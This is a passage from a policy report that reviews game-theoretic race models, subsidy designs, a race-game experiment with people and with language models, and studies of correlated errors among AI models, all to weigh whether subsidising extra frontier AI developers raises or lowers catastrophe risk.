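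- For two labs it is 2 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 1 × 3/5 = 0.5 + 4.5 = 5.0 per cent.
- For three labs it is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 3/6 = 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent.
- For four labs it is 4 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 3 × 3/7 = 1.0 + 9.6 = 10.6 per cent.

A higher hurdle means that labs turn down more delay and race faster:

| | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
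|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In the model, four labs already spend everything on research except the 5 per cent reserved for safety. Adding a fifth lab can't make them spend a larger share on research, so the chance of catastrophe stays at 81 per cent.

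The calibration is illustrative. Gan takes the 75 per cent figure as an input from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chooses κ so that three labs spend half their computing power on research. Starting from 25 per cent instead lowers the hurdle for three labs from 8.3 to 1.7 per cent, and a common rule then reduces the risk from 25 to 3.8 per cent. If the starting risk is below about 12 per cent, no value of κ makes three labs race at the assumed speed. Forethought's case for several projects depends on a chance of misalignment catastrophe below 10 per cent, so its supporters have little reason to accept Gan's figures.

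### Why the fourth lab adds risk

The hurdle is higher with four labs than with three only because each lab counts a quarter of the industry's hazard instead of a third. The fourth lab slightly weakens the incentive to hurry, because each lab's chance of winning is smaller. In Gan's formula, arriving a month sooner is worth 2.5 per cent of a lab's expected value with two labs, 2.75 per cent with three and 2.66 per cent with four.

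That follows from Gan's assumption that, at any given speed, the industry's total hazard is the same however many labs there are. He assumes this so that he can study incentives separately. In reality, opening a new lab would not make the systems in existing labs any less dangerous.

Gan therefore also tries a version in which each lab has a fixed hazard of its own. The hurdle is then 7.5 per cent for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Labs become slightly more patient when a fourth and fifth are added, but in his calculations the total risk still rises with each lab from one to five, because each brings its own chance of disaster. Four labs working at the three-lab pace would have an 84 per cent chance of catastrophe. They would go slightly slower than that, so the figure would be between 75 and 84 per cent.

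Both versions are reasons not to add a fourth lab, but the remedies differ. A limit on speed can solve the problem if it is haste, but if the problem is an extra source of accidents, the government needs to make sure that the lab it funds is unusually safe.

The model also makes two assumptions that matter for a subsidy, namely that each new lab brings its own computing power and its own business worth B. If the labs had to divide a fixed amount of ordinary business instead, the hurdle would rise more steeply, from 4.3 per cent for two labs to 12.3 per cent for four. A subsidised lab might also take scarce chips from the others. Gan reports that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts some of those resources towards speed.

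The labs in the model are also identical, whereas a subsidised newcomer would probably start behind. With Gan's value of κ, a lab two years behind three leaders that are level with each other has about a 5 per cent chance of winning the prize. Such a lab would hardly change the leaders' incentive to race, but it would also do little to check them.

### Common rules, publication and restraint by one lab

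Under Gan's common rule, the risk is 6 per cent, but the labs almost stop capability research and the takeoff period lasts 51 months longer. If the rule can delay the end of takeoff by no more than 12 months, the risk with three labs is 47 per cent, which is still lower than the 53 per cent for two labs racing without a rule. Within the model, a government could therefore add a third developer and still lower the risk, provided it could enforce a one-year delay.

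A strict rule also means that each extra developer adds much less risk. Even if each lab carries its own fixed hazard, five labs at the slow pace would together have just under a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The rule would be hard to enforce, because a lab could still improve its chance of winning the prize by secretly speeding up.

Requiring more safety work without limiting speed helps less. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the labs respond by putting all the rest into capability research, and the risk falls only from 75 to 54 per cent. He therefore expects the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits signed in September 2026, not to slow the race.

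In the model, immediate open publication has the same effect as a common rule. If every lab publishes its capability findings right away, all advance together and none can get ahead. Each lab's research also raises the hazard at every lab, so a lab that speeds up bears the full increase itself. Both reasons for racing disappear, and the labs slow to the 6 per cent path without a rule requiring it.

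This result holds only if everybody publishes everything immediately. A lab that delays publication gets a head start, and labs have a reason to hurry if research stays private. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals who could use the findings, and he counts only loss of control, so his figures exclude criminals who use published methods to build weapons. By Gan's reasoning, sharing within Bengio's network would end the race among its members but not the race between the network and the companies.

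Restraint by a single lab achieves far less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its research to the level of the rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, a drop about a quarter as large as the rule would bring. The restrained lab has almost no chance of the prize, so the other two race mainly against each other. Replacing one of the three companies with a slow public developer would have a similar effect, but adding one alongside them would not, because all three companies would still be racing.

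### When two rivals slow down without a rule

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment and react to each other, whereas the labs in Gan's model choose one speed and keep to it. Safety research and institutions improve at a constant fraction, g, of the fastest speed at which a firm can develop AI. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research and institutions can handle. Each firm's profits grow with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrink with its rival's, at a rate β.

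The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, advancing only as fast as safety does. If both race, their profits grow faster than under pacing by (1 − g)(α − β). Fudenberg and Koh express the danger as a constant rate, which they call the effective hazard. When it is lower than this gain in growth, both firms prefer racing and pacing breaks down. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up growth of (1 − g)α. When the effective hazard is higher than (1 − g)α, a firm does better by slowing for a while even if its rival is determined to race, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

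Between these limits, both outcomes are possible. For example, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race should race too. A promise or an outside monitor could help, because each firm needs only to trust that the other will pace. At an effective hazard below 0.5, they would need a binding rule.

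Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that stays within safe limits gives up less growth. This gives governments a reason to fund safety research instead of subsidising another developer. But in Gan's model, racing labs speed up when safety research becomes more productive, and lose between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain.

Hidden capabilities make cooperation harder. Suppose a firm releases a new model eight months after building it, and its rival learns about the model only then. If safety advances at half of full speed, a firm that secretly starts racing gains a lead equal to four months of full-speed work before the rival can respond. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing fails whatever the delay when the danger is low, and can survive any delay when the danger is high enough. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. They suggest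 that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased models.

Armstrong and colleagues found that more information usually makes a race more dangerous, which seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model use information to judge how close the race is, but they choose once and cannot react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react, and they use information to catch a rival that breaks an informal agreement. Real developers can also change course, so Fudenberg and Koh's account of information is probably closer to the truth, though published test scores can still encourage a company that has fallen behind to cut corners on safety.

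### How far competition pushes the frontier

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) compares two competing firms with a monopolist. Each firm advances at a fixed speed until it decides to stop for good, and the danger comes only from pushing the technology further. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both go at least as far as a monopolist would. They also go no further than the point at which a firm would stop even if it believed its rival had just stopped for good.

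In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm's market share depends on how advanced its technology is. With parameters they use in their charts, a monopolist stops at a technology level of 1.9, after running a 44 per cent chance of disaster. Two firms may go as far as 3.5, which raises the chance to 78 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh solve only the two-firm case, but they note that the argument for the upper limit extends to more firms. If three firms shared the market by the same formula, the limit would be 3.9 and the chance of disaster up to 85 per cent. With five firms, the figures would be 4.3 and 89 per cent, so the fifth firm would add far less to the maximum risk than the second.

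A second firm does not always add risk. If a rival's progress lowers a firm's profits but leaves the percentage gain from its own next advance unchanged, two firms stop advancing at the same point a monopolist would. The effect of adding a developer therefore depends on how customers reward a lead, which a government could try to measure before subsidizing another developer.

These results assume that each firm sees immediately when its rival stops. If firms take long enough to notice, both may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stopped would fall behind for a long time before its rival noticed and stopped too. Distrust makes this worse. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a rival may be of a type that never stops. If each firm thinks its rival is likely enough to be of this type, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.

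When trust is low, faster news about whether a rival has stopped can even make firms less willing to stop. In one example, each firm puts the chance that its rival would ever stop at about 1 in 12. If news takes 2.5 units of time to arrive on average, the firms can still agree to stop together. If it takes 1 unit, each prefers to keep going until it sees the other stop, so neither stops. If it takes half a unit, a firm is again willing to stop first, because a reasonable rival would follow quickly. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm, even if a large one would help.

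More developers would probably make the trust problem harder, although Fudenberg and Koh study it only for two firms. If each rival independently has a 90 per cent chance of being willing to stop, a firm can be 90 per cent confident that stopping will work when it has one rival, but only 66 per cent confident when it has four. A subsidy could help by requiring the new developer to accept inspection and to stop when the others do.

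### The cost of a sole developer

None of these four papers counts abuse of power by a sole developer as a loss, so they cannot show that fewer developers would be safer overall.

The omission means that the models' assumptions make a monopoly look good. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, a lone team has nobody to beat, so it takes every precaution and the chance of disaster is zero. Enmity between teams can make a rival's victory bad for the losers, but the model never treats that victory as a disaster for everyone else. In Gan's formula, setting N to 1 removes the prize term and leaves r, so a lone lab behaves as if it were under a common rule and the risk is 6 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, so their model would show no loss if a monopolist used its AI to take over a state.

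A simple calculation shows how much the omitted risk of a power seizure could matter. Suppose that a seizure is as bad as losing control of AI, and that having three independent labs would rule it out. Let q be the chance that a sole lab which avoids an accident then seizes power. Under Gan's main scenario, the sole lab avoids both disasters with probability 0.94 × (1 − q), and three racing labs do so with probability 0.25. The two are equal when q is 73 per cent, so only somebody very pessimistic about the sole lab should prefer the race. Under his scenario with a 25 per cent racing risk, the threshold is only 22 per cent. Both thresholds would be higher if three labs could not completely rule out a seizure.

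The models also leave out the possibility, which Bengio hopes for, that well-behaved systems could contain a rogue one. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at one lab destroys the value of every lab, however capable the others' systems are. If a second developer could stop half of the first one's accidents, adding it would increase risk by less than these formulas imply.

A rule that applies to all labs changes the comparison most. In Gan's main version, three labs that obey a strict rule have the same 6 per cent risk as a sole lab, so any reduction in the chance of a takeover would justify keeping all three. With the weaker rule, which allows only a year's delay, three labs are better if q is above 44 per cent.

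## Models of subsidies: which developer is paid, and for what

In most of the race models above, adding a developer raises the risk, but a government can also choose which developers to subsidize and for what. It can make computing power cheaper for every developer, for the leader, for a weaker company or for a public laboratory, and it can pay for any use of that computing power or only for safety work. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how these choices affect the chance of a disaster.

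Each developer in their model buys computing power at a price r and divides it between making its AI perform better and making it safe:

- Performance: p = B · Xp^β
- Safety: s = A · Xs^α · p^(−θ)

Xp and Xs are the amounts of computing power spent on performance and on safety, and B and A measure how productively the developer uses them. The exponents β and α measure how fast the results grow as computing power increases. With an exponent of 0.5, quadrupling the computing power doubles the result. Safety is expressed as odds, so s = 9 means the odds are nine to one (a 90 per cent chance) that the developer will not cause a disaster.

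The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety unless the developer does more safety work. The exponent can also be zero or negative, as when customers refuse to buy a self-driving car that is fast but unsafe.

One developer wins a prize, and each developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster, which cancels the prize and makes every developer lose an amount d. In another version, only the winner can cause a disaster.

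### Cheaper computing for everybody

If the price of computing falls and identical rivals all buy c times as much for both safety and performance, the odds of safety are multiplied by c^(α − θβ). This follows from substituting the performance formula into the safety formula. The extra safety work multiplies the odds by c^α, and the extra performance divides them by c^(θβ). Cheaper computing therefore makes identical developers less safe exactly when θ is greater than α/β.

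When α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. If a developer starts with odds of 9 to 1 and quadruples both kinds of work, its odds rise to 12.7 to 1 when θ is 0.5, stay at 9 to 1 when θ is 1, and fall to 4.5 to 1 when θ is 2.

Developers would also divide their computing power differently, but the threshold stays the same. In an example with two identical developers, the loss each would suffer from a disaster is half the value of the prize, and A is set so that the chance of disaster starts at 9.8 per cent. If the government halves the price of computing, the equilibrium risk falls to 8.7 per cent when θ = 0.5 and rises to 11.2 per cent when θ = 2. In the second case, each developer raises the share of its computing power that it devotes to safety from 25 to 30 per cent, but its performance grows too fast for the safety work to keep up. A company could therefore meet a grant condition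 on its safety share while becoming more dangerous.

The size of θ for frontier AI is an open question. Jensen and colleagues can cite many experiments on how performance grows with computing power but far fewer on safety. In one of the safety experiments, Bai and colleagues (2022) found that helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as the models got larger. This is mildly encouraging, but training a chatbot to avoid harmful answers is very different from keeping control of a system that can do AI research.

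### Paying one developer

A government can also give a discount to one developer and leave its rival to pay the full price. Continuing the example with θ = 2, the equations give these results:

| Discount for one of two identical developers | Its chance of winning if there is no disaster | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 9.8% |
| 50% | 57% | 10.3% |
| 80% | 64% | 10.7% |
| 98% | 78% | 9.7% |
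| 99.9% | 88% | 7.0% |

A moderate discount for one developer raises the risk for the same reason that cheaper computing for everybody does. A huge discount lowers it because the rival can barely compete, so the favoured developer can stop worrying about performance and spend its cheap computing power on safety. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make the chance of disaster as small as the government likes, but in this example even a 98 per cent discount only returns the risk to about its original level.

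The result depends on developers wanting performance only because it helps them win. If a more capable AI system also earns more money after the race is won, the favoured developer has a reason to keep improving performance. A subsidy of this size would also nearly create a monopoly, and this model, like the earlier ones, does not include any loss from the winner abusing its power.

### Bringing a weaker developer level

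If one developer is instead twice as productive as the other at improving performance (its B is twice as high), with everything else as before, the risk of disaster is 12.3 per cent without a subsidy. A subsidy that halves the price the stronger developer pays leaves the risk at 12.3 per cent. Halving the price the weaker developer pays raises its chance of winning from 41 to 47.5 per cent and the risk of disaster to 13.5 per cent.

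Jensen and colleagues find the same pattern more generally. When safety reduces performance a lot (high θ), closing the gap between rivals makes both neglect safety, so a subsidy does less harm if it goes to the stronger one. At very high values of θ, it is best to subsidise neither. When θ is low, both are willing to invest in safety, but helping the stronger one can force the weaker one to take risks to keep up. It is then better to subsidise the weaker developer in the version of the model where any developer can cause a disaster. If only the winner can cause one, helping the stronger developer is better whenever θ is above −1.

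This is a serious problem for a policy meant to create evenly matched developers. A second developer can act as a check on the first only if its systems are nearly as good, but when θ is high, that is also when both take the most risks. The policy could still be worthwhile if the danger from a dominant developer is large enough, but its supporters cannot assume that closer competition makes developers more careful.

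Developers in the model cannot enter or leave the race, so the model compares subsidies among existing rivals and does not cover a grant that brings in a new one. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by solving the model for many sets of numbers, not by mathematical proof, so there may be exceptions.

### Paying the more careful developer

It seems obvious that a government should favour whichever developer cares more about safety. In the model, that depends on what caring means.

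A careful developer may think that safety is hard to achieve while its rival thinks it is easy. Jensen and colleagues find that if only the winner can cause a disaster and the two developers' beliefs are far enough apart, it is better to subsidise the one that thinks safety is hard. The money would do little for safety if it went to a rival that believes almost no precautions are needed. If their beliefs differ only moderately, subsidising the less worried developer may do more good. The rule also fails when any developer, not just the winner, can cause a disaster.

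A developer may also be careful because it would suffer more from a disaster than its rival, even though both agree about how hard safety is. For many parameter values, it is then better to subsidise the reckless rival, because this relieves the pressure on it to cut back on safety. A subsidy to the careful developer would increase that pressure. The careful developer also gives up less safety to catch up when it is behind than the reckless one would.

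This would make a strange rule for awarding grants, since companies would then gain by appearing reckless. But it shows that a government needs to consider how the unsubsidised developers will react, as well as whether the recipient has good intentions. Jensen and colleagues note that the problem arises because both kinds of careful developer in their model still want to win the prize, and that a developer that cared only about safety would not face it.

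### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study how the number of firms affects the use of scarce resources. Each firm in their model divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of what they call doom but delays AGI. When more firms split the same total, a larger share of it goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

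They also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, but the firms race anyway. In an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

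Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is worth 100 to the winner if all goes well, a catastrophe costs every firm 200, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent whoever wins. The winner can expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, while a firm that stays out and lets another win can expect −80. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but each would rather win than let another firm win.

Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. When there are few firms, it also lowers the chance of doom once AGI arrives because, as UChicago Harris explains, the firms have room to work on both capability and safety. When there are more firms than the critical number, extra resources raise that chance.

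A subsidy for a new developer can increase the total pool of computing power, not just divide it among more firms. Suppose three firms have 100 units of computing power each. Splitting the same 300 units among four firms would leave each with 75 and raise the risk. If a government then bought another 100 units, all four could have 100. If four is above the critical number, the added units raise the risk further. If four is below it, they lower the risk, and the subsidy as a whole could either raise or lower it.

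Whether a subsidy enlarges the pool depends on the supply of chips. If factories cannot make more chips for a year or two, giving machines to a public laboratory leaves fewer for everyone else, and the fixed-pool result is a better guide than Gan's result for a fourth lab, which assumes that the pool grows.

Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then giving the remaining ones enough support to work on both safety and capability, which is nearly the opposite of the proposal to support more developers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that consolidation improves welfare in some circumstances. To act on this advice, a government would need to know whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number, which depends on how firms value AGI and how likely they think a catastrophe is. As in the other race models, the danger of a takeover by a sole developer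 could change the conclusion.

### A cautious public developer

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a new public project that puts safety ahead of speed can improve welfare in some circumstances, partly because AGI might come from the careful project and partly because private firms might slow down in response. They find a similar effect when a private firm credibly commits to going slowly. Its rivals have less reason to rush, and all the firms can end up better off.

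The commitment has to be believable, which may be difficult for a government. Ministers can promise that a public laboratory will go slowly, but a later government could order it to catch up, especially if a foreign rival seemed to be winning. A company that expected this would have no reason to slow down. A law limiting the laboratory's spending on capability would be more convincing than a statement of its mission, although a parliament could repeal it.

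Rivals may also respond differently to an additional cautious developer than to caution by an existing one. The contest in Jensen and colleagues' model helps to explain why. Suppose that two equal companies each have a 50 per cent chance of the prize, and a public laboratory enters with half the performance of either. Each company's chance falls to 40 per cent. Two of its incentives change:

- A small improvement in performance now adds slightly less to its chance of winning. The gain is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the chance of winning, so it falls from 0.25 to 0.24, or by 4 per cent.
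- The company also has less to lose from a disaster. With the prize worth 1, its loss falls from 0.5 + d to 0.4 + d.

If a company would lose less than twice the value of the prize in a disaster, what it has to lose falls by more than 4 per cent, and it first shifts towards performance. If it would lose more than that, it first shifts towards safety. A cautious public developer is therefore more likely to make its rivals more careful if they already fear a disaster much more than they want the prize. Shareholders can lose no more than they have invested, which suggests that d, the company's loss from a disaster, is low, although its managers and staff could also die.

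The laboratory's size also matters, because the companies can ignore it if it is far behind. To stay close to the leaders, it would probably have to spend a great deal of money or take more risk than its mission allows. The very large subsidy in Jensen and colleagues' model would solve that problem by letting a public laboratory lead and still spend heavily on safety, but as the dominant developer it would need other checks on its power.

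### Paying for safe conduct

Governments could also pay developers for what they do instead of for taking part. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) uses evolutionary game theory to compare punishing unsafe developers with rewarding safe ones. In this kind of model, higher-earning strategies spread through a population as others copy them.

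Rewards and punishment can both reduce risk under some conditions, but too much punishment can suppress innovation that would have been worth its risk. Rewards avoid this problem. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, a later account of the research, reports that in several scenarios rewarding safe developers made development faster while keeping it safe. The added speed is an advantage if precautions remove the danger, but if society also needs time to prepare, as in Gan's model, it has a drawback even when every developer follows the safety rules.

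A fine and a reward of the same size give an existing developer the same reason to behave safely. Whether a government fines a developer $10 million for an unsafe release or pays it $10 million for a safe one, the developer is $10 million better off choosing safety. But rewards make the industry more profitable and attract new developers, while fines may drive weak ones out. A government should therefore lean towards rewards if it wants several developers, and towards fines if it worries mainly about racing.

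A discount on computing power can also act as a reward if it covers only safety work. In the earlier example with two identical developers and θ = 2, halving the price of all computing raised the risk from 9.8 to 11.2 per cent, but halving it for safety work alone lowers the risk to 8.4 per cent. Cheaper safety work also leads the developers to spend about 11 per cent more on performance, but the extra safety work outweighs this.

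The same computers can be used for safety work or capability research. Jensen and colleagues point out that a funder who offers cheap computing cannot easily control how developers use it. Suppose a company already spends $10 million on safety, and a government gives it $10 million in computing power for that purpose. The company can run its existing safety work on the free computers and move its own $10 million to capability research. To prevent this, the government would have to require more safety work than the company did before and check the logs. It would also have to decide what counts as safety work, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions better may also make it more useful to customers.

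*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) considers safety spending by a company that sells other businesses access to its model. These businesses bear some of the costs of unsafe output, so they will pay more for a safer model. Audits and fines raise the seller's safety investment without public money, but they reduce its profits and may slow adoption. Subsidies raise both investment and profits at the taxpayer's expense. Competition among these businesses generally raises safety investment too, which is encouraging for everyday safety, but this is competition among customers rather than frontier developers. Customers also would not pay for protection against a catastrophe whose costs fell mostly on other people.

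### Who keeps the money

A subsidy meant for a small company can end up with a large one. For example, if the supply of chips cannot grow and every buyer gets a subsidized discount, buyers bid up the price until most of the subsidy goes to the chip seller.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, describe a subtler way this could happen. An established developer sells use of its model to a company that adapts it for the public, and a rival developer enters the market later. The longer the company works with the first model, the better it knows that model and the less it gains by switching. The established developer may therefore charge a low fee at first to make the company dependent.

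A subsidy for each use of the model increases use and can make a high fee more profitable. The established developer may then raise its fee by more than the subsidy and share less of the technical information that would help the company switch to the rival. For example, if a $2 subsidy leads the developer to raise its fee from $10 to $13, the company pays $11 after the subsidy, $1 more than before. Xu and colleagues also find that a small subsidy can benefit both developers, the company and its customers. This can happen when the established developer was already charging a high fee and restricting information, because the subsidy may lead it to lift the restrictions and let the company switch later.

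*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models a developer that rents computing power to two competing companies, which use it to fine-tune the developer's model. Computing subsidies help consumers only when computing and data preparation are already fairly cheap. When these are expensive, measures that make the two companies compete on price work better. Subsidies can also raise the profits of both the developer and the companies.

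Both papers measure commercial and consumer gains, not safety, and neither covers whether a subsidy creates another frontier developer. Their results do add a reason not to use vouchers for existing models to promote independence, since part of the money may go to the developer that the small companies already depend on.

### Conditions the models favour

None of the safety models gives much support to a moderate, unconditional subsidy that helps a weaker company catch up with the leader, unless making AI safer reduces its performance only slightly. The models support some other kinds of subsidy, but the case for each depends on an assumption that nobody has tested on frontier developers.

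| Form of subsidy | Model that supports it | Untested assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computing for all existing developers | Jensen and colleagues | Safety improves fast enough with computing power to offset the danger from higher performance |
| A very large subsidy for one developer | Jensen and colleagues | The favoured developer stops pushing performance once it is far ahead, and does not abuse its position |
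| More resources for a small number of firms | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The number of firms is below the critical number |
| A cautious public developer | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Companies believe that it will stay cautious, and slow down in response |
| Rewards for safe conduct | Han and colleagues | The government can tell safe conduct from unsafe conduct before a disaster |

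## Experiments: race games with people, and shared errors among AI models

The race models assume that developers will give up safety for speed when a rival is close. Bengio's hope of avoiding a single point of failure assumes that several laboratories' systems will not all fail together. Researchers have tested parts of both assumptions in low-stakes experiments, in which people played a race game for a few pounds and AI models answered test questions.

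### A race between two players

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. The 340 who finished played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 point each for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

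From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. When the race ended, the player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, or the two split the prize if they were level. Only a winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

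These rules give players a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. In a nine-round race, the expected length, two players in the 60 per cent group who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, the extra half step wins the whole prize, and that player averages 103 points after allowing for the risk of a setback. But if both choose Unsafe in every round, they average only 27 points each.

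| Maximum chance of a setback | Unsafe choices after the first round | Average points each if both are always Safe | Average points each if both are always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 56% | 59 | 7 |

Players chose Unsafe more than half the time, even when they would lose almost everything by choosing it together. Contrary to Fernández Domingos and Han's predictions, the 90 per cent group was not more careful than the 60 per cent group, and people who took more risk in a separate gamble did not take more in the race.

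The researchers added the 10 per cent group later. Its players chose Unsafe more often, but that may partly reflect their nationality, since 69 per cent of them were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. The difference is not statistically significant in the analyses of later rounds that adjust for nationality and other characteristics.

The clearest pattern is that players copied each other. In one analysis, a rival's Unsafe choice more than doubled the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next round, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. In the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being riskier than others, the link was less than half as strong for a player who had just chosen Safe, and it narrowly missed statistical significance.

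The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the player who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result is barely significant and depends on including first-round choices in the analysis. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effects of being behind have the opposite sign.

If companies copy each other as the players did, a cautious public developer could make its rivals more careful, and a reckless newcomer could make them less careful. But the players saw each other's choices after every round, whereas companies can hide a decision to skip a safety test.

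### What the game leaves out

Every participant had exactly one rival, so the experiment cannot show whether rivalry makes people less careful or whether a third competitor would make them even less careful. To test this, researchers would need to have some people play alone and others play against one, two or four rivals. The nearest evidence comes from earlier contest experiments, which Fernández Domingos and Han review. People in those experiments often took more risk when they had little chance of winning or when the winner took most of the rewards. An added developer lowers everyone's chance of winning, so these findings give some support to the fear of racing, although the results varied with the details of the contest.

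Online workers are also poor stand-ins for AI companies. The participants were 28 years old on average and played for a £2 prize in a session of about 20 minutes. A company has far more money at stake, but it also has lawyers, safety staff and a reputation to protect, so it could be more or less careful than the participants. The game also has no hazard externality, because a setback hurts only the player who took the risk. In the 10 per cent group, two reckless players earn slightly more than two careful ones.

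Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game and extended it to up to five players. In two-player races, the share of Unsafe choices over the first five rounds ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for people. In races with three to five players, Unsafe choices did not consistently rise or fall as the number of players grew.

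This is weak evidence that extra competitors are harmless. Adding players also lowers everyone's earnings under the game's rules. If all choose Safe, each gains 1 point a round with two players but loses 0.2 with five. It is unclear how well the models understood the game. One small model that Pham and colleagues tested in detail recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. The researchers describe their findings as exploratory.

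### How correlation changes the arithmetic

Suppose three developers each have a 5 per cent chance of a serious failure. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3 per cent, and the chance that all three fail is 0.05³ = 0.0125 per cent, or 1 in 8,000. If the failures are perfectly correlated, both chances are 5 per cent, the same as with a single developer.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose part of each developer's 5 per cent comes from a common cause that would make all three fail together, such as a flaw in a training method they all use, and the rest is independent.

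| Share of each developer's risk that has a common cause | At least one fails | All three fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 0.0125% |
| One tenth | 13.4% | 0.51% |
| Half | 9.8% | 2.5% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

The argument against adding developers is that it raises the chance of at least one failure, and the argument for it is that a failure might be contained because all three developers are unlikely to fail. Correlation between failures weakens both arguments, but it weakens the second at much lower levels. If a tenth of the risk is shared, two extra developers raise the chance of at least one failure almost as much as if they were independent, but the chance that all three fail is about 40 times higher than under independence.

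Some of the benefit remains when developers share part of the risk. If a tenth of the risk is shared, three developers are about a tenth as likely to fail together as a sole developer is to fail. If half is shared, they are only half as likely.

### How often models make the same mistakes

The largest comparisons use multiple-choice tests. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Helm, a public ranking of language models run by Stanford University. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. For 349 models on a second ranking, run by the company Hugging Face, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. The researchers also had 20 models rate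 how well applicants' CVs matched job descriptions, and again found that the models' errors were strongly correlated.

Assuming that models choose among wrong answers at random underestimates how often unrelated models would make the same error, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) addresses this by using other models' answers to estimate how often two wrong answers would match by chance.

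Similar results appear outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they move together perfectly. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated quantities they could not look up, and the correlation between different models' errors was 0.59. With that correlation, averaging 30 estimates is only as useful as averaging 1.65 independent ones.

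These comparisons each involve only two models, so they cannot measure how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three models each fail on half of the questions, and every pair fails together on a quarter. All three might fail together on a quarter of the questions or on none.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. A standard statistical model based on the errors shared by each pair of AI models predicted 2.3 per cent. Seventeen problems is a small sample, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail. Still, the result suggests that pairwise comparisons can make a group of developers look safer than it is.

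### Whether a different developer helps

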